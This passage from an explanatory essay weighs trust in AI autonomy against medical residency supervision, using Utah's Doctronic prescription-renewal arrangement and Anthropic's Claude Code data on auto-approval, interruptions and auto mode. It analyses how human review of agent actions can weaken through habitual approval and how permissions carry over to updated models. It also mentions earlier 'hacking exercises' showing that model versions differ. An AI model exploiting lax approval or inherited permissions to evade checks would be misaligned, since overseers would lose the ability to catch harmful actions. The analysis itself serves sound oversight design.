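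An attending who has doubts about a resident can take over immediately. Under Utah's arrangement with Doctronic, a patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor in a particular case, but only the state or Doctronic can end the whole arrangement. Either may do so at any time and for any reason, while the medical board can only advise.

Utah has also given similar permission to other companies. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Legion Health is allowed to renew some psychiatric drugs. In the same article, the health law scholar Michelle Mello thinks most of the drugs Doctronic renews are low risk, but she warns against letting AI's role grow faster than anyone intended. Yesil reports that Nolla Health is moving into first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, so Doctronic's results with renewals are very weak evidence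 that an AI can write one safely.

### Programmers and coding agents

Claude Code writes and runs programs on a user's behalf. In early 2026, it asked permission before each action by default, but users could let it approve its own actions for a whole session. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had used the tool about 750 times.

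Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. In Anthropic's account, users stop reviewing every action and step in only when needed, much as an attending moves from direct to indirect supervision.

Experienced users may interrupt more often because they use automatic approval more, rather than because they watch more closely. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing permission, but with automatic approval the only way to stop it is to interrupt. The study also doesn't show that experience alone made people more trusting. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may come from users learning to adjust the settings. People who dislike working with an agent may also quit long before their 750th session.

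The longest one in a thousand of the agent's turns also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic calls the gap between what models can do and what users let them do a "deployment overhang." The Decoder reports that Anthropic pointed to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. But no attending would leave a resident alone with a procedure that the resident gets right half the time. A user can reasonably give such a model a five-hour task only if failure would have minor consequences and be easy to notice.

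Anthropic has since made auto mode, a more independent setting, the default for most individual and team plans. One reason it gives in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* is that users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests, which suggests that many were clicking out of habit. But careful users could have the same approval rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user refuses 30. If she reads carefully, those 30 may include all 10 harmful ones, but if she refuses at random, she will usually catch none.

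Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. But if most users had stopped reading the requests, manual review was an easy standard to beat. Under the new default, people who never change their settings give the agent more freedom than before, so the developer has made part of that decision for them.

### Trust after a model update

Trust in Doctronic's system was mostly presumptive at first. As a credential, the company's proposal cited its own study of a different task, covering 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. The reviews in phases 1 and 2 are supposed to provide the experience with renewals that grounded trust requires, but the state has to rely on what reviewers report, like a committee judging a resident its members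 have never watched.

A programmer who lets Claude Code run unchecked in her first session also relies on its reputation or on a first impression. After 750 sessions she has better evidence for her trust, but that evidence may come from easy tasks. Her permission also covers whatever she asks for in the session, whereas a resident who has placed 50 central lines alone still needs separate permission to put in a chest drain.

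Her experience may also be with a model she no longer uses. In Anthropic's data, the longest turns grew smoothly as new models came out. If users had gone back to checking every step after each release, those turns would probably have become shorter for a while. People seem to have carried their trust over from one version to the next, even though versions can differ a lot, as the hacking exercises described earlier show.

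The Utah agreement could also let a new model start with its predecessor's permissions, which a hospital would not do for a new resident. The agreement's phases are based on the number of patients, whichever version of the model treats them, and Doctronic proposes to update the model regularly and use clinical outcomes in training. A new model introduced after the first 1,250 patients would start in phase 3, with doctors checking 5 to 10 percent of its work, unless the state or the company decided otherwise.

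Doctronic's system has to log every decision, so the company could repeat much of the checking with little work from doctors. It could run a new model on the 1,250 earlier cases and ask doctors to review only the decisions that changed, which would be 25 cases if 2 percent changed. This would miss mistakes that both models make and questions that only the new model would have asked a patient. To find those, doctors would have to review some of the new model's own cases before the prescriptions reached the pharmacy.
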